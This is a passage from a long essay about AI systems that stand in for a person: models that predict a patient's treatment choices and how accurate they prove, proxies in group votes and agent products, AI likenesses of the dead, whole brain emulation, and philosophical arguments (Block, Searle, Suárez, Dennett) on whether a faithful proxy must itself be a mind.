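Her argument is convincing when the record contains a clear statement or nothing useful at all, but many records fall in between. Perhaps Joan never mentioned ventilators, but she complained about every day of a hospital stay, dreaded losing her independence and took a risky operation to keep walking. None of these facts settles whether she would want a ventilator, though a model could combine them more consistently than a tired family can. The model would have to use facts about other people, such as how often those who dread dependence refuse a ventilator. But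 Joan's daughter would also rely on her general knowledge of people when interpreting the same passages. So evidence about Joan and statistics about others are harder to separate than Marchegiani's dilemma requires.

A retriever also leaves the final guess to people who are correct about 68% of the time, and its search can miss relevant passages. A builder could show the family both a prediction and the passages. Neither Marchegiani nor the P4's proposers have tested which arrangement leads to better decisions.

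### What the tests have found

The P4 remains a proposal. In April 2026, Earp and colleagues wrote that they were still working on a detailed prototype and had not formally tested it. Existing tests use other methods.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest system to a personalized patient preference predictor (P4). Two of the researchers, Starke and Jox, had doubted that a P4 was feasible. The team used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographics, one used the kind of information in health records, and one added personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

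This result looks less impressive when compared with always predicting the most common answer. In the sample that Meier and colleagues drew from the same survey, 63.3% of people wanted resuscitation. If the proportion was similar among the 1,811, always predicting yes would have been right about 63% of the time, so using information about the person made the best model only about seven points more accurate.

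Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave GPT-4 a series of choices between two cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of surviving long term, limits on health, and cost. The 50 patients were synthetic, generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted 20 more with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 64% after ten examples and 53% after five. Guessing would score 50%. In a later abstract, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the same group cautions that the accuracy of about 70% came from data in which preferences were very similar, and that it was still unclear whether a model could predict how individuals differ.

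Language models may not be the best tool for deciding on a person's behalf. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether they could learn a person's moral preferences about allocating kidneys from 20 of that person's own decisions. The examples produced little or no consistent improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same examples predicted the person's other decisions with 82.4% accuracy, or 76.1% when people could also express indecision, so the examples contained plenty of information about the person that the language models didn't use.

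Earp and colleagues are more optimistic, partly because of the 85% reported in the first version of the interview study. They say a P4 with about that accuracy would do much better than most relatives. But the 85% is a share of retest agreement, and giving the most common answer also scores well on that scale. On another survey, *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found that giving everyone the average answer reached 92.6% of retest accuracy, while a language model reached 89.0%. These figures can't be compared directly with the 68% for surrogates, which is a plain percentage of correct answers.

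On current evidence, software predicts treatment choices about as well as relatives do. Critics argue that this isn't enough to justify the cost, the loss of privacy and the strain on families who disagree with the prediction. Earp and colleagues reply that an equally accurate model could still help by making predictions quickly, representing patients who have no relatives, and relieving relatives of the feeling that the decision rests on them alone. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, a 2022 interview study, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using a predictor but thought surrogates should decide how to use it. The other five said they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests and would have had no use for a predictor.

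### Representing someone in a group

A proxy could also stand in for a person when a group makes a decision, such as by voting or drafting a joint statement. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), Daniel Jarrett and colleagues at Google DeepMind say a model represents a group member faithfully if putting it in that person's place leads the decision procedure to an equivalent outcome. They fine-tuned language models to stand in for members of groups that were trying to reach a consensus, and concluded that the approach is feasible.

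This standard allows a proxy to be wrong when its error makes no difference. Suppose Joan sits on a committee of five that votes on a bypass, and each of the other four is equally likely to vote either way. Her vote decides the result only when the others split two against two, which happens in 6 of the 16 possible cases. If her proxy is wrong 30% of the time, it changes the outcome in 0.3 × 6/16, or about 11%, of votes.

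Using proxies for everyone creates a different risk, which is that errors in the same direction can change the result of a vote. In a village of 1,000 people, for example, 520 oppose a bypass and 480 support it. If each proxy has a 10% chance of being wrong in either direction, the errors mostly cancel and the opponents still win about 95% of the time. But if the proxies turn 10% of opponents into supporters and make no errors the other way, only 468 votes are cast against the bypass and it goes ahead. Models do share biases of this kind, as Peng and colleagues found with attitudes to hiring algorithms.

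A vote by proxy also removes the meeting that might have come before it. At that meeting, Joan could have heard about the flood survey and changed her mind, or changed someone else's. A model that reproduces only the vote she would have cast beforehand leaves out both possibilities.

### Proxies for living users

A living person can check a proxy's work, so even a rather inaccurate proxy can be useful. In May 2025 Google announced a Gmail feature that drafts replies from the user's past emails and files and imitates their usual tone. If Joan were alive and used it, each message would be hers, like a letter typed by a secretary, as long as she read and corrected the draft before sending it. If she sent 30 drafts a day without reading them and 2% misstated her views, about four wrong messages would go out under her name each week.

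Other products take actions as well as write text. OpenAI released a ChatGPT agent in July 2025 that could fill in forms and make purchases in a web browser, and designed it to ask permission before taking actions with significant consequences. A good request for permission tells the user what she is agreeing to. Joan can decide for herself if the system asks "Shall I offer Alan £310,000 for the field?", but she has to trust it if it asks only "Shall I go ahead?"

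The law generally treats the authority to act for someone as separate from knowing what they want. A power of attorney, which lets one person sign for another, ends when the person who granted it dies. So no model could sell Joan's house on her behalf after her death, and her executor could treat a model's output only as evidence of her wishes.

Software can already create obligations for living people. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every American state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person has reviewed its terms. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. That chatbot represented a company and wasn't a model of a person, but someone whose proxy makes a promise may not be able to disown it either.

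### Likeness and authorship

In May 2025 an Arizona court sentenced Gabriel Horcasitas for killing Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, in a road-rage shooting in 2021. Pelkey's family played the court a video of an AI-generated likeness of him, speaking in an imitation of his voice. The likeness said at the start that it was an AI recreation, told Horcasitas that in another life they could have been friends, and spoke of forgiveness. The judge said he loved the video and had heard the forgiveness in it. He imposed ten and a half years, a year more than the prosecution had requested.

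AI produced the face and the voice, but Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the words. She said she wasn't ready to forgive Horcasitas herself and had tried to write what her brother would have said. She was making a substituted judgement, much as a relative does for a hospital patient, and it may have been a very good one. The technology added no evidence that he would have forgiven his killer. If Wales had read out the same words and introduced them as her belief about her brother, the court would have learned just as much about his views.

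The video probably affected people more than a reading would have, because people respond to a face and a voice. That makes it important to tell an audience who wrote the script as well as that the speaker is artificial. Joan's son, for example, could write an argument against selling the house and have her system deliver it in her voice. His sister would then mistake her brother's objections for their mother's.

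A P4 could also produce a judgement from a model of the patient without looking or sounding like her, for example by printing "would probably refuse, 80%" in plain type. This estimate would need more checking against her record than the previous example, though people would be less likely to mistake it for her.

### When a proxy should decline to answer

A proxy doesn't have to answer every question. Suppose Joan's system faces 100 decisions that she settled in diaries it hasn't seen. It is 90% sure of its answers to 40 of them, 70% sure of another 30, and only 50% sure of the last 30, where it is guessing. Suppose too that its confidence is accurate, so it gets 90% of the first group right, 70% of the second and 50% of the third. The table shows what happens if it answers only above a certain level of confidence. In the last column, her daughter answers the remaining questions and is right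 68% of the time.

| Minimum confidence | Questions answered | Accuracy on those | Correct answers from the system | Correct answers with the daughter's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 72% | 72 | 72 |
| 70% | 70 | 81% | 57 | 77 |
| 90% | 40 | 90% | 36 | 77 |

The system raises its accuracy from 72% to 90% by declining 60 questions, but it gives half as many correct answers. Whether this is an improvement depends on who answers the rest. Handing the 30 hardest questions to the daughter helps if she is right on more than half of them. Handing over the next 30 gains nothing, because she is right 68% of the time and the system 70%. The questions that are hard for the system may also be hard for her, in which case the figures in the last column are too high.

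The calculation fails if the system's confidence is misplaced. If it is right on only 28 of the 40 questions it answers with high confidence, its accuracy on them is 70% rather than 90%, and the answers her children trust most would be the most misleading. They could check for this with the held-out diaries before relying on the system.

People's confidence is a weak guide to how well they know a partner's wishes. In the Swiss study, participants correctly answered an average of 1.9 out of three questions (63%) about their partner's treatment wishes. Those who said they knew these wishes very well got about half a question more right than those who said they didn't. A rough calculation from the adjusted results suggests that if only the most confident 36% had answered, accuracy would have risen to about 68%. A system could instead decline to answer when it finds no relevant passage in the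 archive or when the options are close. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 predicted choices better when the treatments differed more clearly.

The worse a mistake would be, the more confident a proxy should be before it acts. If buying Joan the wrong novel is five times as bad as interrupting her to ask, the proxy should buy only when it is more than 80% sure it has the right one.

A ventilator is different because declining to answer can also decide the matter. In an emergency, doctors usually treat a patient whose wishes they don't know. Suppose Joan's family thinks that wrongly letting her die would be ten times as bad as wrongly keeping her alive. If q is the probability that she would refuse the ventilator, withholding it has an expected harm of 10 × (1 − q), and using it has an expected harm of q. Withholding is better only if q is above 10/11, or 91%. For a family that thought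 wrongly letting her die was only twice as bad, the threshold would be 67%. If the predicted probability were 80%, the first family would use the ventilator and the second would withhold it. Joan could have set the threshold herself by writing in an advance directive how sure her family should be that she would refuse.

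## What a simulation of the whole mind would add

Joan's family has to work with probabilities because nobody can ask her what she wants. If a computer could run a copy of her brain, her children could ask the copy about the ventilator or the house. Nobody can build such a copy yet, but a system trained on her diaries is already possible.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes as the original, down to a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation in this sense, and it tends to fill gaps in the diary with plausible guesses. A faithful emulation of Joan would recall a childhood event if a trace of it remained in her brain and would otherwise report that it couldn't,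 except when Joan herself would have misremembered.

### From a preserved brain to a running program

Builders would have to preserve the brain with chemicals soon after death. They would then cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope, which can show individual synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell signals to another. Software traces each cell from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

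The resulting wiring diagram doesn't determine what the brain does. The builders also need to know how strong each connection is and how each cell responds to its inputs. In one of the simplest rules, a cell gathers charge from incoming signals, leaks some of it, and fires when the charge reaches a threshold:

charge now = 0.9 × charge a moment ago + strengths of the inputs that have just fired

Say the threshold is 1 and the cell has one input, which fires at every moment. The wiring diagram is the same whether the input's strength is 0.3, 0.15 or 0.09, but the cell first fires at the fourth moment at 0.3 and at the eleventh at 0.15. At 0.09 it never fires, because the charge can't rise above 0.9.

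Electron microscope images show little about the molecules that set the strengths of connections between neurons. Researchers can estimate these strengths from the type of cell, or adjust them until the model's activity matches recordings from a living brain. But different sets of strengths can produce the same activity, so a model that matches the recordings could still respond wrongly to something new.

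Finally, the program needs a body and surroundings, which can also be simulated. Sights, sounds and hormones have to reach the brain, and its signals have to produce speech or movement.

The builders must also decide how much detail to copy. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) describes levels ranging from large functional modules through networks of firing cells down to single molecules. The lower levels require enormous computing power and huge quantities of simple facts, but much less understanding of how the brain works. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation would probably need to include at least the electrical and chemical activity at synapses. In principle, a program could make Joan's grudge and her reading of the neighbour's letters reinforce each other without copying any of her cells, but no existing theory of the mind is good enough to base such a program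 on.

### Worms, flies and mice

The table shows how much of each animal's brain researchers have mapped at the level of single connections.

| Animal | Neurons | Share mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | All |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | All |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 0.00007% |

A complete map hasn't yet led to a complete emulation, even for the worm. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, runs 136 of the worm's neurons in a simulated body, which follows chemical signals in a realistic zigzag. It doesn't reproduce most of the worm's other behaviour.

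The fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 includes more than 127,000 neurons and about 50 million connections. They took the wiring from a map of one fly's brain and adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the connections, to fit what was known about how flies respond to sugar. Of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming circuits, 91% were correct, even though its neurons are silent until stimulated and it largely omits the chemicals that change a brain's general state. Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report.

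These tests compared the model with flies in general, not with the fly that supplied the wiring. Genetically identical flies differ in lasting habits, such as whether they tend to turn left or right, so the 91% figure is not evidence that the model behaves like that particular fly. A copy of Joan's brain could likewise behave convincingly like a human without behaving like Joan.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed to have connected an emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model is based on Shiu's, and the company had not released the new part, the connection to the body. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, but no one has a wiring diagram of a whole mouse brain.

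Researchers can already simulate much of a mouse cortex, the brain's outer layer, without such a diagram. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The team used general databases of cell types and connections, so the model represents a typical mouse cortex, just as a demographic prediction represents a typical surveyor.

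### The distance to a human brain

The largest piece of human brain mapped in this detail is about one cubic millimetre of tissue that surgeons removed during an operation for epilepsy. The images take up 1.4 petabytes, and images of a whole brain would take up at least 2 million petabytes. Software identified about 16,000 cells in the sample, but the first release included only 104 that people had checked. Checking took more than 3.5 hours per neuron. At that rate, checking the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million working years.

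Better software should greatly reduce this. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a full map of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years, with $7 billion to $21 billion for checking alone. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, says he now thinks five years and $100 million would be enough, thanks to methods for enlarging tissue, labelling neurons in different colours and tracing them automatically. He expects the first human emulation within "the next few decades", and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar forecast. The two forecasts aren't independent, since one of Schons's co-authors works at the Allen Institute.

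Computing power is less of a problem than measurement. Lu and colleagues have simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. But they estimated the connections from scans that divide the brain into blocks three millimetres across, each containing nearly two million neurons on average. After they tuned the model to brain scans, its predictions of how people would rate emotional images correlated with the actual ratings at 0.655. That is a respectable result for one narrow task, but a model could achieve a similar one without simulating any neurons.

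The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a review in which Ruohan Zhang and colleagues argue that a model of one person's brain can be only as accurate as the measurements behind it. In surgical patients, a single fine probe has recorded up to about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain individually. Anyone building an emulation would therefore have to infer how most neurons behave from their preserved structure, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. If Joan's family buried or cremated her without preserving her brain, they can't use this method.

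### Models trained on brain recordings

Researchers can train a network to predict a brain's activity instead of copying the brain's wiring, much as a language model learns to predict text. The best-known example, from *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025), models the part of a mouse's cortex that processes vision. The data included 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in mice watching videos.

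One part of the network estimates what reaches the mouse's eye, and another accounts for its movement and pupils. A shared core, trained on eight mice, combines this information, and a final part uses the result to predict each neuron's activity. For a new mouse, the researchers kept the core fixed and retrained only the other parts. The resulting network predicted the new mouse's neural activity more accurately than a network trained on that mouse alone. Like the prior in a person model, the core supplies what mice have in common, so there is less to learn about each one.

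To measure accuracy, the researchers correlated predicted activity with recorded activity for videos the model hadn't seen. They then adjusted for how much a neuron's response varies when a mouse sees the same video again. If the raw correlation were 0.4 and the highest that this variation allowed were 0.5, the adjusted score would be 0.8. Like dividing a survey score by retest agreement, this adjustment raises the score, so the adjusted score doesn't show how much of a neuron's total activity the model predicts.

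Simulating the whole mind can make a large difference. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* reports recordings of 29,608 neurons in mice that were looking at photographs, but analyses only the 14,504 that responded reliably when the same photograph was repeated. Some of the unreliability is measurement error, and some presumably reflects other activity in the mouse's brain. Joan's decision about the house would depend mostly on what was already in her mind, which models of responses to pictures predict least well.

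Models of this kind also struggle to predict far ahead. Networks trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending that to about two minutes would take recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms. Adding recordings from two other fish didn't improve predictions for a young zebrafish, so sharing data between animals doesn't always help as it did with the mice.

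Scientists at Stanford are planning a similar project for people. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), they intend to train a model of the human brain on data they will collect over five years, though its usefulness and feasibility are still in question. Scanners that cover the whole brain average over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so such a model would be much coarser than the mouse one. But it could capture reactions that letters don't. If Joan's brain had reacted strongly whenever she heard the neighbour's name, a scan might have shown it, but her children would still have to work out whether the reaction was anger or remorse.

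### Reconstruction from what a person leaves behind

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered whether a far more intelligent system could one day reconstruct a person from writings, recordings and other records. Turchin has written about future systems resurrecting the dead in this way. Such a system would read Joan's letters much more closely than any current model can. It could compare them with the neighbour's letters, her medical records and everything her friends wrote about her.

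However intelligent an AI system was, it could use only evidence that exists. Suppose 60% of people in Joan's position would have privately wondered whether they had been unfair to the neighbour. If her letters would have been the same either way, Bayes' rule leaves the probability that she wondered at 60%. If a Christmas card contains a phrase that someone with such doubts is three times as likely to write as someone without them, the odds rise from 1.5:1 to 4.5:1, and the probability to 82%. A more intelligent system would find more phrases like that, but only if Joan had written them.

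We don't know how many private thoughts leave traces that a good enough reader could detect, so this kind of reconstruction might work better than now seems possible. But a system that built one complete Joan would have to fill every remaining gap with a guess, so it could produce a coherent mind that fits every surviving record but differs from hers.

### How much of a mind reaches behaviour

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed human activities from typing to memory tasks and found that people typically process about 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A very fast typist, for example, hits about ten keys a second, and each character of English text carries about one bit because a reader can usually guess the next letter from those before it.

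At that rate, 16 waking hours (57,600 seconds) a day for 60 years add up to

10 × 57,600 × 365 × 60 ≈ 1.3 × 10^10 bits

or about 1.6 gigabytes. A human brain has at least 10^14 connections, which is about 8,000 for every bit. Joan's archive would be far smaller. If she wrote 500 words a day for thirty years, at five characters a word, it holds about 3.4 megabytes of information, or one part in 460 of the lifetime total. On these figures, her records couldn't come close to determining the state of every connection in her brain.

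The 10-bit rate is a doubtful measure of what behaviour reveals. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate counts only what changes the outcome of a task. Pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes doesn't. Joan's daughter might have known from the sound of the keys that her mother was writing to the council, so a video of Joan's life would contain more information about her than the estimate allows. In other ways the estimate is too high, because people don't work at full speed for 16 hours a day and some of the bits aren't about the person. When Joan copied out a list of map references, most of the information came from the map.

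The number of connections isn't a measure of information either. Describing one connection might take several bits, or none if the connection is the same in everyone. Many differences between brains may matter little. Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in as many as 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections, although worms behave very much alike.

Even exact figures wouldn't show how much detail a proxy needs, because its prior already supplies whatever Joan had in common with other people. Thirty-three yes-or-no answers would be enough to pick her out from everyone alive, since 2^33 is about 8.6 billion, but they wouldn't describe her. Recording how she would settle 1,000 yes-or-no decisions takes at most 1,000 bits. Her archive contains far more than that, but it may not contain the information the proxy needs, since several megabytes about drainage won't show whether she forgave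 the neighbour.

### What each approach could supply

The table compares what the four approaches could supply if each worked as well as its supporters hope.

| Approach | Memories she never expressed | Unfamiliar situations | Learning | Consistency across topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with her records | Guesses based on other people | Good if the records bear on the question | From notes or new training, but not necessarily as she would | Uncertain |
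| Model trained on her brain activity | Some, if they affected the recordings | Good if they resemble what she faced while recorded | Only with new training | Limited to what the recordings cover |
| Reconstruction by a future system | Better guesses | Good if the guesses are right | As she would, if the guesses are right | High, but perhaps not hers |
| Emulation | Whatever her brain retained | As she would respond | As she would, if its connections can change | The same as hers |

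The clearest advantage of an emulation is that it could draw on memories the person never expressed. Any private doubts Joan had about the neighbour would have left some trace in her brain, even if she never mentioned them in her letters. Her letters already contain her reasons about the bypass, so on that subject an emulation might do little better than a good language model.

The advantage in learning depends on copying more than the brain's wiring. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) lists the way connections change over time among the things an emulation has to replicate. If the connections stayed fixed, the copy would be a snapshot, like a trained language model, and Joan's copy couldn't form lasting memories of what her children told it.

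Consistency is harder to judge, because Joan wasn't always consistent herself. Her emulation might defend the wetland one moment and look forward to a quicker drive the next. A language model could contradict itself in the same way, but perhaps only because it retrieved different passages each time. In the emulation, both remarks would come from one set of memories and feelings, so the contradiction would be evidence about Joan.

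### Asking an emulation what it values

Some people have hoped that emulations could show what humans value. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* mentions that they might provide a "ground-truth" for human values, but doesn't examine the idea. Schons took up the subject partly because he thought putting human thought and behaviour directly into AI models might make them act more in line with our values. He is now less certain, given how fast AI is developing.

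Joan's children would still have to ask an emulation of her what she valued and interpret its answers, as they would have with Joan herself. It might tell a doctor that it valued its health and then buy cigarettes on Friday. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that knowing everything a person would do isn't enough by itself to determine what she wants, so her children couldn't tell from even a perfect emulation's behavior alone whether Joan wanted to smoke. Looking inside the emulation might help, but its billions of firing cells would be unlabeled, so her children would have to interpret them with the same assumptions about people that they bring to her diary.

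But an emulation would let them ask questions that the real Joan never heard. They could offer it the pill that permanently removes the craving. Leaving aside whether this would be wrong, they could also restart it a hundred times from the same saved state and vary who speaks first about the house. If it decided to sell in 95 of the runs, that would be strong evidence that her view didn't depend on the order. If the decision did depend on the order, they would still have to choose between the two answers.

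## Whether a faithful proxy must itself be a mind

An emulation could answer questions that no system trained on Joan's records could answer reliably, but her children might not need one. Some cheaper system might give the same answers by other means. The argument that none could do so has four steps:

1. A fully faithful proxy answers as the person would in any situation.
2. No store of answers can cover every situation.
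3. So the proxy has to compute its answers from something much more compact than a list of them.
4. The only compact thing that yields all the right answers is the person's own mental organisation.

If all four are right, a fully faithful proxy for Joan has to be an integrated mind simulation, in which her memories, feelings and motives affect one another as they did in her. Showing that the simulation was conscious would require separate arguments.

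### How much faithfulness a proxy needs

The definition of full faithfulness in step 1 needs a small correction because Joan wavered on some questions. A proxy that matched her exactly would waver as often as she did and for the same reasons.

Even with the repair, the argument applies only to proxies that have to handle any situation, and few people need one that good. "Any situation" includes Joan winning the lottery or going blind, but her children only want to ask about a house. For a narrow enough purpose, a store of answers such as an advance directive works well. If the form lists 12 medical conditions and 6 treatments, Joan can fill in all 72 boxes in an afternoon, and a doctor can look up her answer without modelling her.

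### Block's table of conversations

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) imagines a machine that stores every conversation two people could type in an hour in which one of them always replies sensibly. When a visitor types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. Each time the visitor types again, the machine narrows its list to the conversations that match the whole exchange so far. Programmers would have written all the replies beforehand, and Block suggests that they might keep them convincing by writing what his Aunt Bertha would say.

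Suppose that ten different words could come next at every point in a 1,000-word conversation, and that the visitor types half the words. The conversation could go 10^1000 ways, but a well-designed table has to hold only one reply to each thing the visitor might say, so 10^500 conversations are enough. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so a table that used one atom for each conversation would run out after the visitor's eightieth word.

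Block estimated that the machine would need 10^1500 conversations to cover a full hour, and he accepted that it might never be possible to build. It only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition that counts anything as intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever people say to it. His machine can do that, yet he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". The programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the entries.

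A table for Joan would have the same feature, and it would be a problem even with unlimited storage. Somebody would have to work out what she would have said in each of the 10^500 conversations before storing it, so building the table would still require predicting her. Block notes that such a machine could in principle arise by cosmic accident, but Joan's children couldn't tell the correct table from the wrong ones unless they already knew her answers.

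Block also describes a simpler machine that combines a few stored conversations with the tricks of ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. ELIZA picked out key words such as "father" and replied with stock questions about them. Weizenbaum's secretary still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. A system that used a few of Joan's favourite phrases and often changed the subject might satisfy her friends for ten minutes, but it couldn't give her view of the bypass.

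### What a compact system has to contain

Language models already compute their replies from a compact set of parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, yet it will produce a reply in any of those 10^500 conversations. It may have memorised some sentences, but it has no room to store every reply. This doesn't show that the replies would be Joan's, and according to step 4 they won't be unless the model reproduces her mental organisation.

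Different mechanisms can give the same outputs over a limited range. A pendulum and a weight bobbing on a spring depend on different forces, but a clockmaker can adjust them to keep the same time when the pendulum's swings are small. If the pendulum swings 10 degrees to either side, each swing takes only 0.2% longer than a tiny one, but at 90 degrees it takes 18% longer. An ideal spring takes the same time however far it stretches, so the two no longer match when the pendulum's swings are large.

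Person models can diverge from people for the same reason. Suppose a system gives Joan's known answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, and her family wants to ask it ten more. There are 2^10, or 1,024, ways to answer the new questions, and all of them are consistent with a perfect score on the old ones, but only one matches what Joan would say. The model's prior makes some patterns more likely than others, but it will favour the wrong one where Joan's reasons were unusual, and the old questions may not have revealed that they were.

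In *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky gives an example from astronomy. Early astronomers predicted the planets' movements with circles that turned on other circles, an arrangement that didn't much resemble the solar system. Later astronomers calculated from moment to moment how simplified planets pull on one another. This model was so accurate that when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers could deduce that Neptune existed. An astronomer using circles could have added another circle to fit the new path, and would have had no reason to look for another planet.

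But two different mechanisms can also give the same output for every input. One person might multiply 23 by 17 using long multiplication. Another might square 20, the number halfway between them, and subtract the square of 3, the distance from 20 to each number. That gives 400 − 9, or 391, and the two methods agree for every pair of numbers. Block makes a similar point with Martians who behave just as we do but whose minds differ from ours as much as two engineers' solutions to the same problem might differ from each other. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

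So step 4 is false if it means that only Joan's own mechanism could produce her answers. A weaker claim is much harder to deny. Suppose a quarrel on Monday would have changed how Joan answered some question on Friday. A system that always answers as she would must then be in a different state on Friday if it has been told about the quarrel than if it hasn't. The same is true of everything else that could have affected her answers, from the neighbour's plums to a song she loved. The system needn't have neurons or store the grudge in any one place, but something in it must affect its answers in all the ways the grudge affected hers.

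To meet this requirement in any situation, a proxy would need something close to an integrated simulation of Joan's mind, because nearly everything in her mind could have influenced some answer. It would need far less for a single decision. A system could do well on the decision about the house by keeping track of the quarrel, the reconciliation, the price and a few of Joan's convictions, without including her taste in novels.

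Block describes another machine, a robot double of you, that complicates the conclusion even for a proxy with no limits. In place of a brain, the robot has a computer containing a complete description of how your mind works and what state it is in. When someone asks the robot to name its favourite philosopher, the computer deduces that you would say "Heraclitus" and makes the robot say it. Block then replaces the computer with a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and gets the answer right by following a manual in Chinese, without understanding the question.

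Block thinks it is far from obvious that working out what someone would think is the same as thinking it. He offers this as a sketch and warns that people's intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate. If he is right, a proxy might need all the information in Joan's mental organisation and still not have a mind, because it would only be reasoning about hers.

### Models that are not copies

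Opponents of the argument think it confuses representing a thing with reproducing it. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) remarked that nobody expects a computer model of a rainstorm to leave them wet. He held that certain brain processes are enough to produce thoughts about the world, but that running a program is never enough by itself. A model that produces no rain can still help a forecaster find out whether it will rain in London. Joan's children likewise want to know what she would have decided, and for that they don't need a computer that feels torn about the decision.

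The comparison to a simulated storm, which isn't wet, works well for feelings but less well for reasoning. A simulated calculator does add, because its answer is a sum like any other. If working out whether to sell a house is more like addition than like rain, a good enough simulation of Joan's reasoning would itself be reasoning.

Weather models don't show that a proxy for Joan can do without her mental organisation either. A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates how pressure, wind and moisture in each one affect the others, so it is an integrated simulation of a storm, though not a storm itself. A better example for the opponents is GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023. It was trained on about four decades of past weather and makes forecasts without solving the physical equations. But it had far more data to learn from than any model of a person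 has, because nobody measured Joan's thoughts the way forecasters measure the atmosphere every day.

Mauricio Suárez's *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation* (2004) gives two minimum conditions for a model to represent its target. People's use of the model has to direct their attention to the target, and the model has to let a competent, informed person draw specific conclusions about it. The model doesn't have to resemble the target. For example, someone who puts two pens on a sheet of paper, and lets the pens stand for ships and the paper for the sea, can move the pens around and work out that the ships might collide. She would learn much less if the paper stood for the ships and the pens for the sea.

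One of Suárez's examples is Velázquez's portrait of Pope Innocent X. A viewer who knows the period can infer from it what the Pope looked like, some of his personal qualities and something about the Church, even though the portrait is pigment on canvas. Suárez says that a representation can support true conclusions about its target however much the two differ.

Suárez calls a representation true if it supports no false conclusions, and complete if it also supports every true one. A system that quotes Joan's letters accurately and declines every other question could be true but far from complete. The first step of the four-step argument requires something like completeness. Suárez gives good reasons to think that a system can represent Joan with much less. However, he doesn't show that a complete model of a mind could be unlike a mind, and he requires a model to have an internal structure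 that lets people draw the right conclusions.

Suárez distinguishes the rules for working within a model from the rules for applying its results to the target, according to a review of his later book *Inference and Representation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Joan's children would need to agree on how to apply the results. If the system writes "I remember Lisbon", they can reasonably take this as a sign that the diaries mention Lisbon, but they shouldn't conclude that anything remembers the city.

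A close friend or relative can be a proxy for someone without being a copy of them. Joan's sister could speak for her at a meeting without having her memories or her body. Relatives are useful proxies for patients, but they misjudge patients' wishes too often to count as fully faithful. The sister also uses her own mind to imagine being in Joan's place and to allow for the differences between them. Her success shows that a proxy doesn't need Joan's mind, but not that it can work without a mind at all.

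### Dennett's patterns

Dennett held that a thing has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as if it had them, a method he called the intentional stance. On this view, it is hard to call a system mindless if it always answers as Joan would. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argued that a pattern is real if it lets us describe something more briefly than by listing every detail. "She wants to save the wetland and thinks the council doesn't care" is a short description that would help someone predict hundreds of Joan's letters.

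A proxy that answered as Joan would in any situation would show the same pattern of beliefs and desires as she did. For Dennett, that would be most of what it takes to have a mind, so there would be little difference between predicting a mind and having one. Having a mind would also be a matter of degree. A system that answers only questions about ventilators shows very little of the pattern, and one that comes to agree with whoever is talking to it shows a pattern that isn't Joan's.

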